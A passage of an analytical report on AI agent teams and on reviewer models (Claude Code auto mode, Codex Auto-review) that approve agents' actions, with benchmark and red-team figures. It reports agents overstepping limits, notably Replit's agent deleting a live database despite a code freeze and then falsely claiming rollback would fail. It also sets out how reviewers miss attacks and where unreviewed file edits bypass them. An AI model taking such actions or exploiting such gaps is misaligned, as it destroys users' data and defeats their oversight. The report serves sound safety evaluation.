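| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| Average | 45.5% | about 38% | 46.1% | 43.9% |

In financial analysis, the supervisor raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, a relative gain of 80.8%. Financial questions are easy to divide among workers. One can read news and regulatory announcements while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent has to do all this in sequence, and in the example Kim and colleagues describe, it failed to cover all the sources.

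The planning tasks don't divide in this way, because each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with relative losses from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. The supervised team had one worker look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. Only the third worker's job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents also used up tokens they needed for planning.

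Teams with a supervisor did slightly worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks. A company that settles claims or pays suppliers would therefore need to know whether its work resembles the financial questions or the planning tasks. The invoice example resembles both, because agents can look up the order and the delivery record at the same time, but the payment has to wait for the match.

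### The 45% point

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to prevent, while the overhead of coordination remains. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat the single agent.

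That record probably makes the rule look more accurate than it is. Each score on those two benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks, so luck can move it by 20 percentage points either way. A single agent that gets lucky is more likely to score above 45%, and its inflated score also makes the teams look worse by comparison. The averages in the table also include exceptions on both sides of 45%. Decentralized teams beat a single agent's 62.9% on office tasks, and adding a supervisor lowered the score on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%.

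The 45% comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. It is the single-agent score at which the estimated benefit of more agents (0.040) cancels the estimated penalty for adding them to an already successful agent (−0.236). Dividing 0.040 by 0.236 gives 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score, or about 45%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the benefit could be zero or negative. The evidence for the penalty looks strong in a simple test (p = 0.004), but results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and the evidence weakened when the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.105).

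They still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, citing a term that passes the stricter test (p = 0.004). But that term mainly reflects that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which is little help in deciding whether to add agents. The 45% point is best treated as a reason to test a single agent first.

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination improved the predictions very little. The full equation identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, although these came from benchmarks also used to fit the equation.

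It did less well on newer models, wrongly predicting that a hybrid team would be best at web research for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Adding a supervisor raised the success rate from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, whereas supervisors had made almost no difference for the original nine models. Supervisors were therefore still useful with better models on that benchmark, though GPT-5.2's gain of 3 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance.

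### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They base these figures on execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. The figures measure how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, judged by the tokens in the logs. They cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already fail more than half of the tasks.

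The paper also divides a team's final error rate by a single agent's, and reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. The averages in the table above give 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for teams with a supervisor. By this measure, the supervisor prevented most of the extra failures that unmanaged teamwork caused, but supervised teams still failed slightly more often than a single agent.

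Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 to supervisors that catch errors before combining the results, but their own regression doesn't support this. Error amplification has no significant effect on success once the regression accounts for the other coordination measures (p = 0.658), and the researchers say that efficiency and overhead explain the differences better. Each arrangement also has the same amplification value across all models and benchmarks, so the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the arrangements.

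### How agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for agent teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that a language model labelled the traces, using 14 types of failure in three groups. System design failures include disobeying the task's specification and repeating steps. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early, checking incompletely and approving a wrong result.

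*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the shares at 44.2% for system design and 23.5% for verification, which leaves 32.3% for misalignment. Incorrect checks alone make up 9.1%. The percentages have changed between revisions of the classification, as *Maat* (2026) points out, so "about a quarter" is a safer figure for verification. Better checking could help with more than that quarter, because a good checker might also notice that a worker has disobeyed its instructions.

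Newer models still fail in these ways. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the scheme to agents running on three newer models, incorrect checks separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other type of failure.

| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect check | Successful runs with an incorrect check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
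| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of the gap follows from defining an incorrect check as accepting wrong output, since a run that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain one. The last column is more informative, showing that half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also included an incorrect check. A good final result is therefore weak evidence that the checks worked.

Many of these failures are hard for a supervisor to notice. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, about 75% of failures were silent: the team produced a wrong result without any error signal. When three other models were asked to explain the failures, they disagreed about the causes even when given the correct answer. Percentages based on a model's labels, including those from Cemri and colleagues, are therefore somewhat less certain.

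The list of failure types also needs changes for agents that work for different companies and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of the 14 types, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents, but new ones do. For instance, an agent may never discover that another agent can do what it needs.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, since capable people also fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this view with approval. The later results are consistent with it, but they come from different tasks, so they can't show whether the shares have changed as models improved. A case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the argument. Agents in a chain produced a confident forecast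 even though the chain gave later stages no opportunity to check whether the first stage's evidence had any substance.

### How a false statement spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed one false statement through teams of three or four agents. To imitate an ordinary mistake, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source into the first agent's instructions. They counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice, leaving out any that rejected it.

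| Structure | Framework | Share of agents that finally accepted the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain | 89.2% |
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Supervisor and workers | LangGraph | 100% |
| Supervisor and workers | CrewAI | 100% |
| Open discussion | AutoGen | 100% |
| Open discussion | CAMEL | 100% |

In chains, the notice advanced one agent at a time. In supervised teams, acceptance jumped as soon as the supervisor passed the notice on, and in open discussions nearly every agent accepted it within three steps. Repetition speeds up acceptance. If an agent reads messages from three others that have accepted the notice, and each message has an independent 40% chance of persuading it, the agent accepts the notice with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The messages look like confirmation, although all three come from the same notice.

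The teams included reviewer agents, but these didn't reliably stop the error from spreading. In the CrewAI team, the reviewer responded to the manager's instructions and did not read the other workers' messages directly, so it depended on the manager's account. The experiment is a harsh test, though, because models learn to follow their instructions, and a false statement in those instructions is more persuasive than a mistake in another agent's report. A reviewer with no independent record of where the data was stored would also have had no way to detect the error.

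In the supervised teams, the notice reached 100% of agents when it began with the supervisor. When it began with a worker, the figure was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues see the supervisor as a barrier between the workers, but this doesn't mean that it recognised the notice as false. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so if these figures are shares of agents that accepted the notice, as in the first test, even the worker that received it often didn't use it, or the supervisor never called on that worker.

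A supervisor can therefore stop one worker's mistake from reaching the others by not repeating it, but it can also spread its own mistake to all of them. In the invoice example, a payment agent that misreads an amount may affect only its own step. If the supervisor accepts the false statement "bank details updated" and writes it into each worker's instructions, all the workers will start from it.

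Xie and colleagues also tested late corrections. The agent team had accumulated 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when the correction came at the second step, and 3.9 when it came at the sixth. A later correction almost by definition follows more contaminated work, and the measure doesn't show whether it is less likely to succeed.

### Do larger models defer to one another more?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that stronger agents trust one another's conclusions more readily, so better models can make a team worse at correcting itself. They had four agents, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. In the chain version, each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision.

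The paper reports that small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. It gives no table for these figures and does not explain what counted as a correction. High agreement is weak evidence of deference, because four copies of one model may reach the same decision without seeing each other's work. The agents decided separately in one version of the experiment, but the paper gives no agreement rate for that version.

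The clearest data are on the order of the agents. Bajaj and colleagues' summary of approval rates contradicts their claim that order matters more, or at least no less, as models grow.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 |
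| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 |

The effect of speaking order was almost two-thirds smaller with the large Llama model than with the small one. It was still large enough to matter, since an applicant's chances should not depend on which agent speaks first.

Agents can be less sensitive to order and still defer more. If every later agent copied the first, order would matter only as much as the four roles' initial judgements differed. But the paper also states, without figures, that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone. If that holds for the large models, it is hard to reconcile with near-total copying, because the first agent in a chain, like an agent working alone, has seen only the application.

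In the version with separate decisions, a judge model combined the four opinions, much as a supervisor would. The larger model did better in this role. The small Llama judge approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, while the large one approved about 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The paper reports results from only three models, all from 2024, so it doesn't establish that larger models defer more, and it has no evidence on current models.

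### Checking or division of work

None of these experiments removed only the supervisor's checks, so the evidence on how much checking contributes is indirect. On financial analysis, it suggests that most of the gain came from dividing the work. Independent teams, which had no supervisor and never compared their answers, achieved about 20 of the 28 percentage points that supervised teams gained over a single agent. Decentralized teams came within about two points of the supervised ones. A supervisor catching errors can therefore explain at most a modest part of the 80.8% gain.

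Supervised teams had a larger advantage over independent ones in web research and planning, about 11 points in each. Checking may have helped, but an independent team's output is just three answers joined together, so a supervisor could have improved on it merely by choosing one. Decentralized teams did better than supervised ones on both tasks, so agents could get the benefit, whatever it was, by talking to one another.

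The kinds of error Kim and colleagues counted also favour the division of work. Omissions affected 24.1% of the independent teams' results but 8.3% of the supervised teams', a drop the researchers attribute to the supervisor combining the workers' findings. Numerical errors fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. A supervisor can fill a gap in one worker's report with what another worker found, but finding a wrong number usually requires redoing the calculation.

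In a smaller test, the researchers gave web research tasks to teams that combined strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, the teams did better with the strong model as the workers and the weak one as the supervisor than the other way round. This suggests that the supervisor's judgement was not the main source of quality, although the differences were only two to five points on 100 tasks, too small for any one company's result to settle the question. The results give businesses no reason to save money on the workers and rely on the supervisor to correct them.

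## Measurements from models that approve agents' actions

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They edit files, run commands on a developer's computer and connect to other systems, so a mistaken command can delete data or publish a password. Both can ask the user for approval before they do something risky. In spring 2026 Anthropic added auto mode and OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a reviewer model answers these requests instead of the user. Unlike the reviewers in the experiments above, these models stop real actions before they happen, and both vendors have published figures on how well they work.

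### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the design, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds the rules that companies and users can set. Together they give this sequence for each action:

1. Ordinary software applies any fixed permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule sends it to the user, whatever the reviewer model would have decided.
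2. Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's own "allow" rules, except for rules so broad that almost any command could skip review.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. Anthropic's reason is that developers can inspect these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
4. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer model. It gives an immediate yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
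5. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second answer is final.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if something looks like an attack.

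This protection also withholds information the reviewer may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. In the invoice example, the reviewer would receive the instruction to pay suppliers and the €48,000 transfer, but not the email about the new bank. The criminal could not use the email to mislead it, but it also could not detect that the account had changed.

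Anthropic's reviewer did worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, but Ghafouri's judges did much better when they saw the record system's responses. The two tests involve different errors. A judge needs the patient's record to see that a dose is ten times too high, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions contradicts the user's message, which auto mode's reviewer already has.

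The reviewer must block any attempt to send private data outside the company, even if the user asks for it. It may allow other dangerous actions if the user's message describes them exactly. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" does not.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops instead.

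Agent teams need an extra check because a worker agent receives its supervisor's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so anything the supervisor invented looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode reviews the task when the supervisor hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It reviews the worker's actions again when the results come back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

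### How Auto-review decides

Codex starts in a sandbox, where the usual settings let it read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands, but not access the network. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, when the agent asks to go further, for instance to reach a website, edit a file elsewhere or run a command with wider permissions, a second Codex agent approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. This reviewer does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. Requests to operate desktop applications still go to the user.

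This reviewer receives more information than auto mode's reviewer. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the invoice example, it could read the email about the new bank account, including any false statement in it.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way. The agent must find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if the company's policy does not let users overrule the reviewer.

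### Changes since August 2026

Auto mode began as an option, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in it from 14 August. Manual approval remained the default for Enterprise customers, and for developers who use Claude through an API key or a cloud provider, while administrators reviewed the change. This was still the case in late September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

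That exception for Enterprise customers has since ended. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) and Anthropic's newer documentation, from version 2.1.283 an interactive session in a terminal or in the VS Code editor starts in auto mode on every plan. Administrators can still choose a different starting mode or remove auto mode. A project's settings files cannot switch auto mode on, which stops a downloaded project from replacing the user's approval with the model's. On 22 October Anthropic also announced auto mode as the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change in their organisations.

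Auto mode's blocking rules have also changed. In March they prohibited pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By September auto mode allowed ordinary pushes to any branch of the project in use, but still blocked force-pushes and pushes that contained secrets. Anthropic also gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic's August announcement. Each measurement below therefore applies to a particular version of its product.

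### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

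The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the remaining figures come from subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either check blocked would have caught 943 commands instead of auto mode's 937, so adding these people would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

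The testers added so little mainly because they rarely blocked anything. A reviewer who independently caught half of all dangerous commands would have added 5.5 points. Correlation between the testers' misses and the model's explains little of the result, since it is only about 0.09. With no correlation, the testers would have caught about 16 of the model's 116 misses, which would have added only 1.5 points.

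The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone whose own customer database is at stake. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Part of that difference must come from disagreements about how to do the work, but it also suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones. Studies of human reviewers in other kinds of work are a better guide to how a payments clerk or a doctor would perform.

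The 89% comes from a test in which every command was clearly dangerous, so the study contains no false-alarm rate. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used, so the model's result may be based on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases.

### Flagged sessions and the 52 real cases

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

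The 2.4% for auto mode and the 6.3% for manual approval are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, harmful sessions would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

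An earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, collected from Anthropic employees' own sessions. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a model to detect.

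In the same test, the reviewer's quick first answer would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, and its reasoned second answer reduced this to 0.4%. But the second answer also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 overreaching actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. The reviewer reconsiders only actions that its first answer blocked, so the second answer can release a dangerous action but can't catch one that has already passed.

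In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model accepted this as consent to a force-push. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the improvement.

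### OpenAI's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

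The snapshot shows how much less often people have to answer a prompt, but not whether the seven refusals prevented any harm. In a separate sample of actions that users had approved, Auto-review refused 0.9%. At that rate it would refuse six or seven of 720 actions even if none were dangerous. The snapshot also does not show how many of the 713 approved actions should have been refused.

To estimate the catch rate, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases, because real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the cases where an agent overreached by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of the cases where an attacker had planted instructions to make the agent run the attacker's code or send out data. That figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with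 data, although the researchers often agreed with the model's judgment that the cases it let through were not serious.

The 90.3% is close to auto mode's 89% in the tester study, but the two products judged different cases. OpenAI's reviewer was GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and stronger models did better in the company's tests. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues "do not expect this class of system to become a source of deterministic guarantees." People and automated tools had already misled Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI was still working on fixes. An agent that hid its purpose could also write a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

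### The independent test with an 81% miss rate

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 ordinary maintenance requests in simulated computer systems, asking it to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each system contained items the user was entitled to change and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" when job-dev-4812-a belonged to that user but job-dev-4812-s did not.

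The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval, 73.8% to 87.4%).

| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, allowed | Miss rate | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the model | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
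| Never reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

The 93 actions in the second row were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. Each simulated system kept its list of jobs or stored objects in such a file. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it removed the entry from the file instead, without intending to evade review.

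By a rough calculation, the exemption for file edits would by itself raise the miss rate from the 17% found on Anthropic's 52 cases to about 47%. If the model had missed only 17% of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed, it would have allowed about 15. Adding the 51 it never reviewed gives about 66 of 142. The rest of the increase, to 81%, comes from the model's much poorer results on the actions it did review.

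Whether those actions were authorised depended on whose item it was, and the reviewer had little information about that. Ownership and status appeared in the lists the agent had looked up, but Anthropic removes the results of such lookups from what the reviewer sees. The model seems to have relied partly on how broad a command looked. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named one item and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although a different mix of tasks explains some of that difference. Vague wording had no consistent effect. The miss rate was 80.8% for explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, but lowest (72.7%) for one of the styles in between. Rewriting the request would therefore not have solved the problem. The reviewer needed the ownership record, or at least a list of the items the user could change.

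Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from everyday coding, while theirs deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. The task of clearing stored files also raises their overall miss rate, because it accounts for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions and has a miss rate of 92.9%. Giving the four kinds of task equal weight would lower the overall rate to about 75%. In practice, deleting a line from a local file would not usually delete anything in cloud storage, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm from unreviewed edits. Such edits matter more where files control live systems, as in configuration management.

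The measurements also have smaller uncertainties. Claude Opus labelled the actions as authorised or unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The agent ran each request only once. When auto mode blocked an authorised restart, the agent often tried again, and each further block counted as another false alarm.

Auto mode still helped a little in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 with no permission checks. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the model stopped unauthorised restarts of live systems. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April, so the 70.3% may be out of date. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, found that file operations in the working folder still skipped the reviewer in version 2.1.288.

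### Results under attack

An attacker can search for the cases a reviewer misses, so a catch rate on ordinary mistakes does not apply to deliberate attacks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test auto mode with artificial attacks. Improvements after the first round reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

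Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both vendors' products in July with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. The attacks relied on planted instructions.

| Agent | Attack success rate without a reviewer | Attack success rate with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate by about two-thirds. The comparison between vendors is less certain, because Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI released its new version of Auto-review after the test. If the 72 scenarios count as 72 trials rather than 720, a measured rate of 0% is still consistent with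 a true rate of about 4%.

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August the researcher Rehberger succeeded with three different attacks against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Two worked in three of five runs each, and the third worked in four of five. He called these samples small.

### Coding and other high-risk work

Both vendors measured their own products, and both have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic advertises that business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. All the tests, including the independent ones, concern coding agents. A developer usually gives a coding agent a specific written task, and version control can reverse many of the agent's mistakes. A payment agent may work for months under one instruction to pay approved invoices, which contains no consent to any particular transfer. A supervisor would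 then have to judge whether the user's words cover each payment, which is the kind of question auto mode most often gets wrong.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice may still be sound despite the testers' 13.6%, because they were answering a stream of prompts about work that was not their own. A company can follow it by adding "ask" rules for a few serious actions, such as deploying to a live system, and leaving the rest to auto mode. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is less dependable, since Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message. With "ask" rules, people would see far fewer prompts, each about something important. They would probably be more attentive than the testers were, but neither vendor has measured how many more dangerous actions they would catch.

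## Reports of what went wrong in practice

In 2025 Anthropic also tried a supervisor agent in a real business, a small shop in its San Francisco office. An agent named Claudius, which ran on Claude, chose the stock, set the prices, managed the inventory and dealt with customers, as The Decoder reported. At first Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which another agent supervised Claudius.

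### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

Anthropic named the supervisor Seymour Cash and gave it the title of chief executive. Cash set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a chat channel. In one message, Cash said that every financial decision needed its approval and that no item could be priced below a 50% margin.

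Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, a refusal rate of roughly one in nine. Some of the requests were probably fair, and Anthropic does not report how many Cash should have refused, so the share of bad requests it caught is unknown.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund costs the shop the full price of an item instead of the part lost to a discount. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $15, cutting the discounts to 20 would save $160, but tripling the refunds would cost another $300.

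Losing weeks became rare in the second phase. But Anthropic had also moved Claudius to newer models, rewritten its instructions and given it better tools, so the improvement may have had little to do with Cash, the CEO agent. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money "in spite of the CEO".

Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let Claudius collect the money before ordering. Anthropic moved T-shirts and other merchandise to a separate agent, and thinks this worked well because the two agents had clearly different jobs. It also helped that the staff had begun to tire of haggling.

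Several of these changes gave Claudius information it needed to decide, while Cash gave it only a second opinion. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. It also suspects that training models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a supervisor from another vendor might have been just as generous, since other vendors also train their models to be helpful. Anthropic does not report trying one.

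A fixed rule could have done part of Cash's job. The shop's systems held the cost and price of each item, so the checkout could have blocked any sale below cost, however persuasive the customer was. A fixed rule could not have determined whether a customer deserved a refund, but a weekly cap on refunds would have limited the losses. Anthropic did keep firm control over purchases by giving Claudius no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a person to buy anything.

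The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually addressed this with firmer instructions. A limit on the number of rounds, like the one in Microsoft's Magentic manager, would have ended each conversation automatically.

### The onion contract

In one incident, a product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the price had risen by January, the shop would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

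Nobody lost money, but the case exposed a gap in the checks. The human check on purchases might not have caught the contract, because the shop would not have been buying any onions. The only remaining check on the promise was Cash, which had written the terms.

A reviewer model might have caught the problem if it had been instructed to check whether unusual contracts were legal, since the law is public and the request mentioned both the onions and the fixed price. A deterministic control with no legal knowledge could have limited Claudius to selling goods at current prices and sent any other kind of contract to a person. The employee who stopped the contract apparently stepped in by chance, not as part of an approval step.

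Claudius also offered an employee who had reported shoplifting a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the chief executive, Cash, would have to approve the hire anyway. That was weak protection, given how often Cash approved requests.

### Wrong decisions and unnecessary permissions

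The onion contract was a failure of judgement, because making offers to customers was part of the agents' job and they made a bad one. In a failure of permission, the system lets an agent do something its job does not require. In the invoice example, the intake agent makes a failure of judgement if it accepts the criminal's email as genuine. Its ability to edit the supplier file is a failure of permission, and the people who set up the system are responsible for that.

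In many incidents, an agent makes a bad decision (a failure of judgement) and has enough access to turn it into a serious loss (a failure of permission). Better evidence or a better reviewer may prevent the bad decision, and removing unnecessary access prevents the failure of permission even if the agent's judgement does not improve.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

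Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system, and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. When its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

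The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. The agent could write directly to the production database, and the app used that same database for testing, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent showed poor judgement in running the commands, but they were so destructive because its permissions were too broad.

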